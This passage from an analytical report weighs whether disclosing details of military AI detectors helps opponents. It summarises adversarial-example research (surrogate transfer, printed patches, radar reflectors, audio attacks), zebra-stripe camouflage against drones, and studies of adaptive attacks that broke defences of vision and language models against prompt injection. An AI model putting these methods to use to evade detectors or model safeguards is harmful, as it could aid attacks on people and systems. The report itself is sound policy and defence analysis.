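Disclosing the training data alone added 2 points and disclosing the architecture alone added 3, but disclosing both added 8. An item's value to an attacker therefore depends on what has already been disclosed. Releasing the data would add 2 points if the architecture were still secret, but 5 if it were already public. An official who reviews each release separately could approve two that look harmless and miss their combined effect. This gives a little support to the Pentagon's worry about opponents who compile scattered facts, but the result comes from a toy model.

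Each item also reduced the work needed to prepare the attack. An attacker with nothing had to collect and label pictures, then train a surrogate. One with the data only had to train the surrogate, and one with the weights could start on the attack at once. Zhang and colleagues rated these demands as high, medium and low but did not quantify them. Collecting tiny pictures of cars and dogs is easy, but filming and labelling military vehicles from the air could take months. For some opponents, the time a disclosure saves might matter more than how much it improves the attack.

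The report advises the US Department of Defense to deny opponents information about its AI, and to protect weights and training data first. The experiment supports putting weights first, although they add just 2 points for an opponent who already has the architecture and training data. It doesn't support guarding the data more closely than the architecture, since architecture alone helped slightly more than data alone. But that one-point gap is too small to justify the reverse order. It amounts to 100 pictures out of 10,000, and training the surrogate again from another random start could change the result by that much.

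A better reason to protect the data is that they are harder to guess than the architecture. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an opponent facing an image-recognition system could be fairly sure that it ran on a convolutional network. Their advice is milder in a note at the back of their report than in the main text. In the note, they describe the benefit to the attacker as "minor attack advantages" and tell the military to weigh it against the downsides of keeping the details secret.

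The attacker who "knew nothing" may have been unusually lucky, and a real opponent's guesses could be much further off. The team suspected that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that any model trained on similar ones ends up close to the target. To test a poorer match, they heavily blurred the pictures used to train the surrogate, as if the attacker had filmed with a different camera. The attack still cut the network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 18% without the blur. The wrong guess about the architecture was also fairly close, at 32 hidden layers instead of 64, although a note describes the network as having three layers.

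The team also tried two defences. In the first, the owner splits its training data into three parts and trains a model on each. It uses one model and switches to another if somebody steals its weights, so the stolen weights no longer match the model in use. Each model is weaker because it learns from only a third of the data. Under the no-knowledge attack, these models kept 10–12% accuracy, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. The single model kept 8% even when the attacker had its weights. On these figures, splitting the data is better than training a single model only if the chance of theft is above 60–80% and the owner notices the theft immediately.

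The second defence scrambles the pixels of every picture before it reaches the network, in a way the attacker can't easily copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But it also reduced the network's accuracy by 20%, because convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. The network would be less accurate even when no one was attacking it.

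### When the surrogate is a poor match

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most research on transfer gives the supposedly uninformed attacker too much help. The surrogate and the target have usually learned from the same public pictures and sort them into the same categories, but a real opponent might not know which pictures or categories the target uses. To remove that help, the team downloaded about 2 million pictures from Flickr and Google. They trained surrogates on some of these, using up to 25 categories, including tanks, warplanes and police vans, and then attacked well-known classifiers trained on different data.

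With groups of three or four surrogates, the best of these attacks lowered the targets' accuracy by 54 to 61 points. When the surrogates shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 categories, accuracy fell by 58 to 72 points. For the same combination of designs, sharing both increased the drop by about 4 to 11 points, close to RAND's result. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of sharing the data from that of sharing the categories.

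The opponent's own effort mattered more. An attack built on a single surrogate, trained only to tell one category from everything else, cut the targets' accuracy by 21 points. An attack built on three surrogates trained on the larger set of categories cut it by 54 points, without the attacker learning anything about the targets.

A larger experiment found a much wider gap between known and unknown models. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 models to recognise faked pictures of faces. They combined six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, so they could change one factor while holding the others fixed. They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fakes to get past each detector, then tried the altered fakes on the other 59, which gave 3,540 pairings per method.

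An attacker with the target's weights succeeded almost 100% of the time. An attacker using a surrogate model instead succeeded on average 7% of the time with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and 20% of the time with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that allows for small shifts, rotations and noise. The table shows how many percentage points the attacker gained when the surrogate and target had something in common.

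| What surrogate and target shared | Gain with AutoAttack (points) | Gain with Carlini-Wagner (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact architecture | 22 | 13 |
| The kind of pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| The training data | 3 | 19 |
| Only the broad family of architecture | 4 | 7 |

Each of these gains is large compared with an average of 7% or 20%. The ranking also changes with the attack. Architecture matters most against AutoAttack, while pretraining and data matter most against the other method. An owner who doesn't know which method an opponent will use therefore can't set a fixed order for protecting the items. The team trained each detector only once, so they can't say how much of the variation is due to chance.

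Mamede and colleagues also calculated an upper limit for an attacker with many surrogates, none of which had the target's architecture or its full set of training fakes. Each picture had 60 to 80 altered versions, depending on the target, and the success rate rose to 64% when they counted a picture as a success if any version fooled the target. Someone uploading fakes to a website might be able to try that many and keep whichever works. An army can't repaint a truck 60 times, and it may never learn which pattern worked. The border state's rival is closer to the attacker with a single try, although it could do better than average by designing one pattern against several surrogates at once.

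*RAID* (2025), a set of tests for detectors of AI-generated images, also found that architecture matters. It took altered images made against each of seven detectors and tried them on the other six. Images made against a single detector were effective against another only if both belonged to the same architecture family.

### The name of a public pretrained model

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much an opponent gains from knowing which public pretrained model a classifier's owner started from (*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, 2025). They built 352 classifiers from 21 such models and made about 20,000 comparisons, varying what the attacker knew besides the name of the starting model.

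The most useful of the remaining details was whether the owner had retrained the whole network or only its final layers, followed by the training data and, last, the number of layers added at the end. When the owner had retrained the whole network, the surrogates worked much less well and the other details hardly mattered.

The team then tested an attacker who knew only the starting model. This attacker downloads the model and alters a picture until the model's internal description of it is as far as possible from that of the original picture. The attacker doesn't need to know what categories the target uses. This attack worked better than nearly all those using surrogates built with partial knowledge, and often came close to a white-box attack. In a further test on one starting model, knowing only its weights helped the attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing every detail of the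 later training but not the weights.

Unlike the surrogates, this attack worked well even when the owner had retrained the whole network. These results suggest that an owner that names its public starting model gains little protection by hiding the rest. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the attack beat a method that works by querying the target, but this is weaker evidence because they allowed that method only ten queries per picture. They say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

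### Detectors, aerial images and radar

Studies of object detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene, mostly measure how much it helps an attacker to know the architecture family. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterned patches designed to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch made against one version of YOLO, a family of detectors that process an image in one pass, succeeded 87% of the time against another version. Patches made against YOLO models succeeded only 4–30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which first picks out promising regions and then labels them.

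Patches made against a transformer-based detector fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, but patches made against YOLO models fooled the transformer only 16–62% of the time. An opponent who suspects the detector is a YOLO model but isn't sure could therefore make patches against the transformer with little loss of effectiveness.

Other results are less clear. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that transferred well between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, so a mismatch of model families may protect against some attack methods but not others. Camouflage patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) lowered other models' detection scores by about 0.37 on average, but those models were all versions of YOLO. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports strong transfer between programs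 that track several objects through a video and share a design lineage.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a model that finds vehicles from above, much like the border state's detector. They assumed throughout that the attacker had full knowledge of the model, so their results give S(K + d) but not the S(K) we would need to subtract to find how much disclosure added.

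Two other studies of overhead images did test attackers without access to the target model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare satellite pictures of a place taken at different times. Attacks developed on one architecture were much less effective against another than white-box attacks, which use full access to the target. The paper warns against treating this as security, because its tests left out better surrogate models and attackers who can query the target.

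The other study concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) expected attacks to transfer less easily between models for satellite and aerial pictures than for ordinary photographs, because models differ more in how they combine small details with the whole scene. They could still steer the answers of models they had no access to by designing each alteration against several public image models at once.

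A radar study comes closest to measuring how much information about a sensor helps an attacker. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who places corner reflectors (metal shapes that return a strong echo) on or near a vehicle to hide its identity from an imaging radar. The attacker had to choose the reflectors' positions before the radar passed. With one reflector and an estimate of the radar's viewing direction that could be off by 45 degrees, the attack fooled the recognition model 47% of the time. When the attacker knew the exact direction, the success rate rose to as much as 99%.

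The difference of about 50 points exaggerates the value of knowing the viewing direction, because in the exact case the team tested the attack on the same image they had used to plan it. Extra reflectors could also make up for some of the missing information. With no knowledge of the direction, four reflectors fooled the model 69% of the time, and eight did so 82% of the time. The viewing direction also depends on the flight path rather than the sensor's specifications. The attack did need accurate estimates of the radar's specifications, but Lemeire and colleagues didn't test how much worse it would do without them.

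### Has the gap narrowed?

Attackers without access to the weights or architecture of commercial vision-language models have become much more successful. Companies keep both secret, so researchers have to design their attacks on public models. A typical attack alters a picture so that the commercial model describes it as a different picture, which the attacker chose in advance.

In May 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reported success rates of 61% against GPT-5.4, 69% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. The GPT-5.4 rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. By October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* had tested another method on five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using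 1,000 image pairs for each. The new method succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the strongest earlier method. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate rose from 25% to 56%.

Nobody outside the companies can run a white-box attack on these models, so it is unknown how much more often attacks would succeed with full access. If full access would bring success close to 100%, as it did with the deepfake detectors, secrecy still causes about a third of attempts to fail. Attacks improved through better methods, without any new disclosure by the companies.

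Newer models can also resist older attacks. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing method fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time, but it fooled GPT-5 Mini only 47% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 33%. The gap can therefore widen when a company releases a model and narrow again when researchers improve the attack.

The trend may not carry over to military detectors. For the deepfake detectors, the difference between having the weights and using an average surrogate was still 80 points or more in 2026. A detector trained on private drone footage may resemble those specialised models more than it resembles a general model trained on much of the public web. Secrecy is likely to give less protection to a military system built on a commercial vision-language model.

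### Test reports and sensor specifications

No public study has measured how much a test report or a sensor specification adds to an attack, although diplomats are more likely to ask about testing than about the items that have been studied. The existing experiments cover weights, architecture, pretraining and training data, because researchers can vary those on an ordinary computer.

The missing numbers could be large. A rival that had read the imaginary border detector's test report would move its vehicles under trees, raising the share that escape from 17.5% to 40%. That 22.5-point gain is more than twice what the weights added in RAND's experiment. But most armies hide vehicles under trees anyway, so for them the 40% is already part of S(K), and the report only makes them more confident that the tactic works.

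Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Department of Defense assess how leaks of knowledge about its models affect attacks, and that it repeat their experiment on models in actual use. The same approach would work for a test report. Two teams would try to move the same vehicles past the same drone, but only one would have read the report. The difference in how many vehicles they got through would measure how much the report helped. Such a trial needs a real detector and its test results, which few people outside a military or its contractors have.

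## Do such attacks work in the field?

In most of these computer experiments, attackers could alter a picture directly. An army hiding a truck can't alter a drone's video unless it breaks into the other side's computers, so Zhang and colleagues asked what an opponent could do without that access. In their scenario, American forces look for one valuable enemy target with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. The enemy tries to hide it with printed patterns, metal reflectors and altered voice signals.

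### Printed patches on a Jeep

A drone filmed the RAND team's Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On some runs the Jeep carried printed patches, colourful patterns calculated to stop a detector from finding it. Other patches lay on the ground along the route. The team assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of each detector, used only colours that a printer can reproduce, and designed one patch to work at a range of sizes.

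Before the field trial, digital patches pasted into images from the detectors' own data sets cut detection to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches had much less effect. They interfered with the detectors at low altitude, and at 100 feet two of the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working.

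The attacker in this trial already knew everything about the model, so the attack's success rate is the most that disclosure could add. If the patch fails at 200 feet even with that knowledge, publishing the weights wouldn't make it work at that height.

The trial was small, with one vehicle and one method of making patches, from 2019. Zhang and colleagues describe what the printed patches did but give no success rates for them. Attack methods have improved since, so a patch made today might work from somewhat higher, though no method can use detail that the camera doesn't record.

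The team estimated that hiding something from real surveillance aircraft, which fly far higher than 400 feet, could take patches at least the size of football fields, which would rule out moving vehicles. The estimate seems too confident, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills rather than on the aircraft's altitude. A long lens that shows the detector the Jeep clearly also shows it the patch clearly. Patches are likely to fail when the detector can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels. In the border example, a truck was 20 pixels long, so a patch a third of its length would span about seven pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern. The team therefore recommends detectors that work on the smallest possible image of a target. They also suggest enlarging and shrinking each picture before analysing it, since a patch is unlikely to work at every size.

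They added that even a far better patch wouldn't hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for good software to follow it.

This figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as a note in their report states. In real video they are strongly correlated, because each frame looks almost exactly like the one a thirtieth of a second before it. If the patch fools the detector in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next. If the result can change only when the view has changed noticeably, and that takes a full second, the detector will need 100 seconds on average to find the vehicle. If the view takes ten seconds to change, the average rises to nearly 17 minutes.

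The correlation also helps the owner in one way, because detections come in runs too. In the one-second case, the detector would find the vehicle in 30 frames in a row, which is harder to dismiss as a false alarm than a single frame. The owner can also fly the drone around the vehicle to change the angle and distance faster. The 3.3 seconds is a best case for the owner, and the real figure depends on how the drone moves.

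### Radar reflectors and altered voices

The radar trial took place entirely on a computer. It concerned synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along the sensor's path and works at night and through vegetation. The team trained a model to find vehicles in radar images and identify each as one of ten military types. The model scored 57% on mean average precision, a measure of how well it both finds and identifies vehicles.

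The team then simulated a corner reflector only a foot wide on the centre of each vehicle, and the model's score fell to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. An opponent could use this trick without knowing anything about the model, but the owner could reverse almost all of the loss by retraining the model on vehicles with reflectors. When the team did this, the score rose to 56%.

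The team tested the retrained model only against the trick it had just learned, so the repair looks a little better than it was. An opponent might get a different result with several reflectors or larger ones, which the team expected could blot out the scene. But reflectors also show up as bright spots, and an owner who notices them may send a camera to take a closer look.

A transmitter that sends false echoes back to the radar could be more effective, because it could hide objects from human analysts as well as from software. It exploits the way the radar works, not the model, so an opponent would want information about the sensor. In particular, the opponent would have to track the radar very accurately, and no description of the AI would help with that.

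In the audio trial, the team tested a speaker-identification model on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared the audio form of the Carlini-Wagner attack with three crude ways of degrading a recording. The attack adds static too faint to hear, which the attacker calculates using full access to the model. When the team used the attack on a recording of "we plan on retreating", a transcription program wrote "continue forward".

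| What the team did to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowered the volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added ordinary static | 56% |
| Lowered the sampling rate | 32% |

The most effective method was to lower the sampling rate, the number of times per second the recording measures the sound. Cutting it by 10% significantly hurt the model's performance, and people couldn't hear the difference. An opponent could do this without any information about the model.

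The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the inventors of the sophisticated attack designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech. The RAND team found that it could do so every time, but then used it against a program that identifies speakers. An attack calculated for that program might have done better than 70%.

The sophisticated attack failed when the team played an altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, because background noise ruined the effect. In another radio test, even the unaltered recordings arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe. A newer method called FAKEBOB, which requires only that the attacker can query the model, had succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air, but usually in a quiet room with the loudspeaker and microphone side by side.

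Crude methods are also easier to notice. When the team plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, the slowed, muted and noisy ones formed separate groups, but those from the Carlini-Wagner attack were much harder to tell from normal speech. The owner could counter the most damaging trick by reducing every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysing it. An opponent who wants a disguise to last for months may therefore still benefit from having the model's weights.

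Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, since a patch that fools a camera won't fool a radar. They warn against settling disagreements by majority vote, because sensors can fail together. Their example, which involved no attack, is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect the woman correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road.

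### Zebra stripes in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks painted in black-and-white patterns began to appear on social media. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026), a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, compared the paint to the "dazzle" camouflage that the British navy used in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

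The Russian outlet www1.ru reported in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint was meant to counter the cameras on the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine had been using since the spring against supply routes far behind the front. The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, says that a person authorises every strike.

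Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the standard explanation of how the paint might work, which is that a striped truck doesn't resemble the trucks in the images used to train the drone's software. His laboratory's summary, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), adds that any one paint job would have "a brief shelf life". The Ukrainians would retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again.

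The RAND team calculated its patches from the detector's own gradients. Nobody had to calculate the stripes for a particular model, but they are a guess about what will confuse the detector. They are wide and cover nearly the whole truck, so an image clear enough to show the truck will probably show at least some of the pattern. The stripes could therefore work from heights at which a patch with fine detail would not.

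### Did the paint work?

Neither side has published a measured result, and most people who have commented have an interest in the answer. On June 3, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the striped paint on Russian vehicles would not prevent strikes "in any way", as UNITED24 Media reported in *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he would be unlikely to admit it if his drones were missing striped trucks.

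The doubts of Russian war bloggers count for more, because they run against their own side's interest. The channel Two Majors joked that the stripes would help only a truck driving in a herd of zebras. It said that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all recognised the truck and noticed the camouflage, according to Charter97 (2026). This is a weak test of the Hornet, however, because chatbots run on large models in data centres, while a drone's software has to run on a small processor and pick out a distant truck from the air. A system that recognises a truck in a photograph it is given can also miss the same truck when searching a landscape.

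Several specialists thought the result would depend on the drone's sensors. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article that Modern Ghana reposted, Marijan said the paint would offer "very little protection" if the drones mainly used thermal cameras. Stripes don't change an engine's heat. Reports suggest that Ukrainian drones use both thermal and ordinary cameras, but how they combine the two isn't public.

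Human operators are another obstacle. Newdick points out that people spot striped trucks far more easily than dark green ones, so the paint makes sense only where nobody is watching the video. He thinks it was probably meant to prevent detection while the drone searches on its own, before an operator looks at a target. The Ukrainians could even train a drone to find the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and the paint would then make the trucks easier to detect.

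The evidence doesn't show whether the stripes saved any trucks. That would require comparing losses of striped and unstriped trucks on the same roads over the same weeks. The Ukrainians may be able to do that from their own footage, but they have good reason to keep the result secret.

### What the Russians needed to know

To try the stripes, the Russians needed to know that Ukrainian drones were using software to find trucks by their appearance. They didn't need the model's architecture, weights or test results.

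Russian soldiers could have learned that much from the press. On May 8, about three weeks before the photographs appeared, Trench Art (2026), an American newsletter, described Hornets hunting autonomously for supply trucks as far as 100 miles from the front. The soldiers could also have learned it from attacks on their own convoys, particularly attacks that still worked when they jammed the drones' radio links. None of the reports on the stripes traces the idea to an official disclosure by Ukraine or the United States.

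In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers parked with old tyres on their wings, apparently to confuse missiles and drones that identify targets by comparing them with stored images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. Moore had disclosed a weakness and a way to exploit it, but the Russians had already been using the tyres for a year, so they presumably learned almost nothing from the remark beyond a hint that the tyres were worth the trouble.

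The Russians could still learn a lot from a frank disclosure about the Hornet. If they knew that it relied on thermal cameras, they could stop painting trucks and start covering engines. If they knew how it combined data from its cameras, they could tell whether fooling one was enough. A list of the paint schemes in its training data would show which patterns to avoid. Even the date of the next software update would help them decide when to repaint.

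So the stripes support the first premise of the argument against disclosure only for some kinds of information. Once the drones are in action, disclosing that a military uses AI to find vehicles adds almost nothing to what an opponent knows. Disclosing the details that outside specialists still argue about, chiefly the sensors and how the drone combines them, could help an opponent avoid a good deal of painting that doesn't work.

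### How quickly can the owner repair the model?

The Ukrainians haven't said how long it took them to retrain their models for the stripes, or whether they needed to. Brave1 said only that its developers keep adapting as the Russians test new camouflage. The best public guide is still the RAND team's estimate of days to weeks for a countermeasure, though it is based on specialists' judgement rather than wartime measurements.

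The developers can collect thousands of pictures quickly from video, since 100 seconds of footage at 30 frames a second contains 3,000. If the pictures all show the same truck on the same road, however, the model may learn to recognise that truck and little else. The developers therefore need pictures of different trucks, taken from different angles, in different light and against different backgrounds. They can get some of this variety by digitally adding stripes to pictures they already have of ordinary trucks.

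Ukraine is well placed to do this. DroneXL (2026) reported that its defence ministry decided in March 2026 to let partner companies train models on its battlefield data without the data leaving its control. But the work still takes skilled people. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found, a year before the stripes appeared, that drone models on both sides couldn't adapt to new environments without people to modify and train them.

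How much repair speed matters depends on how often the opponent changes the disguise. Suppose each new pattern works perfectly until the owner notices it, retrains the model and updates the drones, and not at all afterwards. If this repair takes R days and the opponent introduces a new pattern every P days, the disguise works R/P of the time, or all of the time if R is at least P.

| Time the owner needs for a repair | New pattern every week | New pattern every 30 days | New pattern every 90 days |
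|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 43% | 10% | 3% |
| 14 days | 100% | 47% | 16% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 33% |

An owner who repairs the model in three days can cope reasonably well with weekly changes of paint, but one who takes two weeks never catches up. Weekly changes are plausible because paint is cheap and the Russians had a second pattern on the road within days of the first photographs, although repainting a whole fleet would take longer. By Newdick's account, Moore worried that programmers could spend a great deal of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next arrived.

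The model in the table overstates the owner's disadvantage, because a detector trained on ten different patterns may rely less on paint and more on shape. The eleventh pattern would then do less damage than the first. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to prepare for every possible pattern. If learning does carry over, the opponent will run out of effective disguises before the owner gives up retraining the detector.

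Hurried repairs can also cause accidents. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. If a drone uses that system to pick out targets, the error could kill people. The drone's owner might accept that risk during a war, or not take the time to check for it.

The owner can't begin to respond until it notices the attack. That was easy in Ukraine, where Russian bloggers posted photographs of the trucks. But a faint pattern that hides a vehicle from software without attracting human attention could go unnoticed for months, and Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks meant to cause misses are hard to detect for this reason. If the owner takes 90 days to notice, cutting retraining from 14 days to three reduces the total delay only from 104 days to 93.

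An owner can find some weaknesses before opponents do by attacking its own system. The RAND team recommended that the US Department of Defense reproduce published attacks, in simulations or physically, to learn which ones matter. The team had tried several and couldn't get some to work, which made them suspect that researchers had published only their best examples. The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme called SABER in which specialists play the enemy and attack military AI. Such specialists could also measure how long the owner takes to notice each attack, which would be a better guide to the harm of a disclosure than the time needed for retraining.

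Fast repair protects most when a disclosure concerns a particular fault in the model. If a test report revealed that the Hornet missed striped trucks, opponents could no longer use that once the retrained software reached the drones. But an opponent who learned that a drone has no thermal camera could exploit that until the owner had fitted one to the whole fleet. Retraining also doesn't fix the general weakness on unfamiliar inputs that the Russians exploited, but every military already knows about it.

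## Is secrecy a reliable defence?

An owner that can't remove a weakness from its detector can still try to stop opponents from finding it. RAND's advice to deny them information follows that logic. Many computer-security specialists would be wary of this approach, having argued for decades against relying on "security by obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because outsiders don't know how it works.

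### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument began with military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. It listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no harm if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a word or number that sender and receiver agree on, has to stay secret.

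Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army could safely give secret codebooks or machines only to its top commanders, because the enemy might capture one in any battle. Officers could memorise a key, however, and change it when necessary. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

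Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the enemy knows how their cipher works. It doesn't oblige an army to publish the cipher, but Kerckhoffs thought military schools should teach it openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. He also exposed weaknesses in ciphers that French experts recommended, and wrote that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve some of these ciphers in under an hour.

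Computer security later adopted his view. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, and to its effect on how people build and maintain systems. When outsiders can study a system, they find flaws that its designers missed. Companies such as AOL and Netflix released user data that they believed to be anonymous, and organisations became more careful only after researchers had shown how to identify people in such data.

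Secrecy also reduces the pressure to repair known flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) quotes an account of software companies that denied their bugs existed and didn't fix them until researchers began routinely publishing the bugs. It points out that the case against obscurity rests on economics and human behaviour rather than computer science. Whether it applies to an army therefore depends on who looks for flaws in the army's systems and who has a reason to repair them.

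### A model has no key

A modern cipher might use a key of 128 random binary digits, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. An enemy who knows everything else about the cipher still can't try them all. If a key leaks, the army picks another at random, and the old one can't decrypt new messages. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the second requirement on Kerckhoffs's list often forget the third, that the key can be changed.

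The closest thing a vehicle detector has to a cipher key is its weights, but they are hard to keep secret and hard to replace effectively. If the detector runs on the drones themselves, every drone carries a copy, so an opponent who captures one could obtain the weights. Replacing them means retraining on much the same video, so an attack built on the old weights may still work on the new ones.

If the toy detector's weights were replaced with truly random ones, a thief could only guess the new signs, and no disguise would work reliably. If retraining instead left 90% of the signs unchanged, a disguise based on the stolen weights would still hide a truck at an ε of 0.25, compared with just over 0.20 before retraining.

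RAND's pixel scrambling was closer to a real key. But it reduced accuracy, and the owner would presumably have to retrain the network each time the scrambling changed.

Hall and colleagues identify another difference. A cipher's design is separate from the private messages that pass through it, so its owner can publish the design and protect the messages. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so an owner that follows Kerckhoffs by publishing the untrained design and hiding the rest shows outside reviewers little about how the trained system will behave.

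### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that a cipher be unbreakable in practice. Nobody knows how to train an image model to an equivalent standard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. In successive studies, researchers defeated ten methods of detecting altered images, seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and all thirteen defences in a later group.

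The seven defences had a common flaw. They hid or distorted the gradient, which made the usual gradient-based attacks fail without making the model more robust. Attackers found other ways to estimate the gradient. In effect, these defences relied on obscurity even though their designs were public.

Adversarial training has withstood attacks better, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary images, takes a lot of computing power for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that the training left out. Other methods guarantee mathematically that altering an image won't change the model's answer, but usually only if the alteration is too small for a person to see, so they are of little use against an army that repaints its trucks.

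Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 well-known defences. Against most of these, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

Some defences for object detectors have survived adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such attacks got past many defences but left one, PAD, largely unaffected. It attributes the stronger results partly to looking for properties common to all patches, since a patch without those properties is also worse at fooling the detector. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses an image-generating model to neutralise patches, kept a detector's score above 90% against one adaptive attack, though only in its developers' own tests. Defences like these come closest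 to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard, because they keep working when the attacker knows about them. But *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in the physical world.

These failures seem to support secrecy, but less strongly than the fall from near-perfect protection to almost none suggests. The later attackers knew about the defences, but they also used stronger methods.

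Google made a cleaner comparison in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in material that a language model reads. The company tested three attack methods against eight defences, with and without adapting the attack to the defence. The adapted attack did at least as well as the unadapted one in 16 of the 24 cases and worse in the other eight. Attackers may not need a description of the defence to adapt to it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attackers who can only query a model can get past leading defences that alter the model's outputs. An army in the hidden-box case can't query the model, so secrecy protects a defence better from that army than from someone with an account on a commercial service.

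The best machine-learning evidence for secrecy comes from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It found that attackers can do better when they develop their attacks on a surrogate model that is defended if the target is defended and undefended if it is not. An owner can therefore lose security just by confirming that its model has a defence.

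Suppose a surrogate model fools the target 60% of the time when both or neither have a defence, and 40% of the time otherwise. An opponent who doesn't know whether the target has a defence succeeds half the time on average, while one who knows succeeds 60% of the time, so disclosure adds 10 percentage points. But it would add nothing if one kind of surrogate worked better against both kinds of target, as Awad and colleagues found. The value of this secret evidently varies with the attack. It also disappears if opponents can safely assume that any serious military defends its models.

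### Who gains more from the information?

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to reconcile two slogans, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he considered how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. These combine into four cases, shown here with examples for the border detector.

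| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: a fault in public software that many other organisations also use | Information sharing: a new fault that an ally's detector has too |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the fact that the drones use AI to find vehicles | Military: the fact that the drones have no infrared camera |

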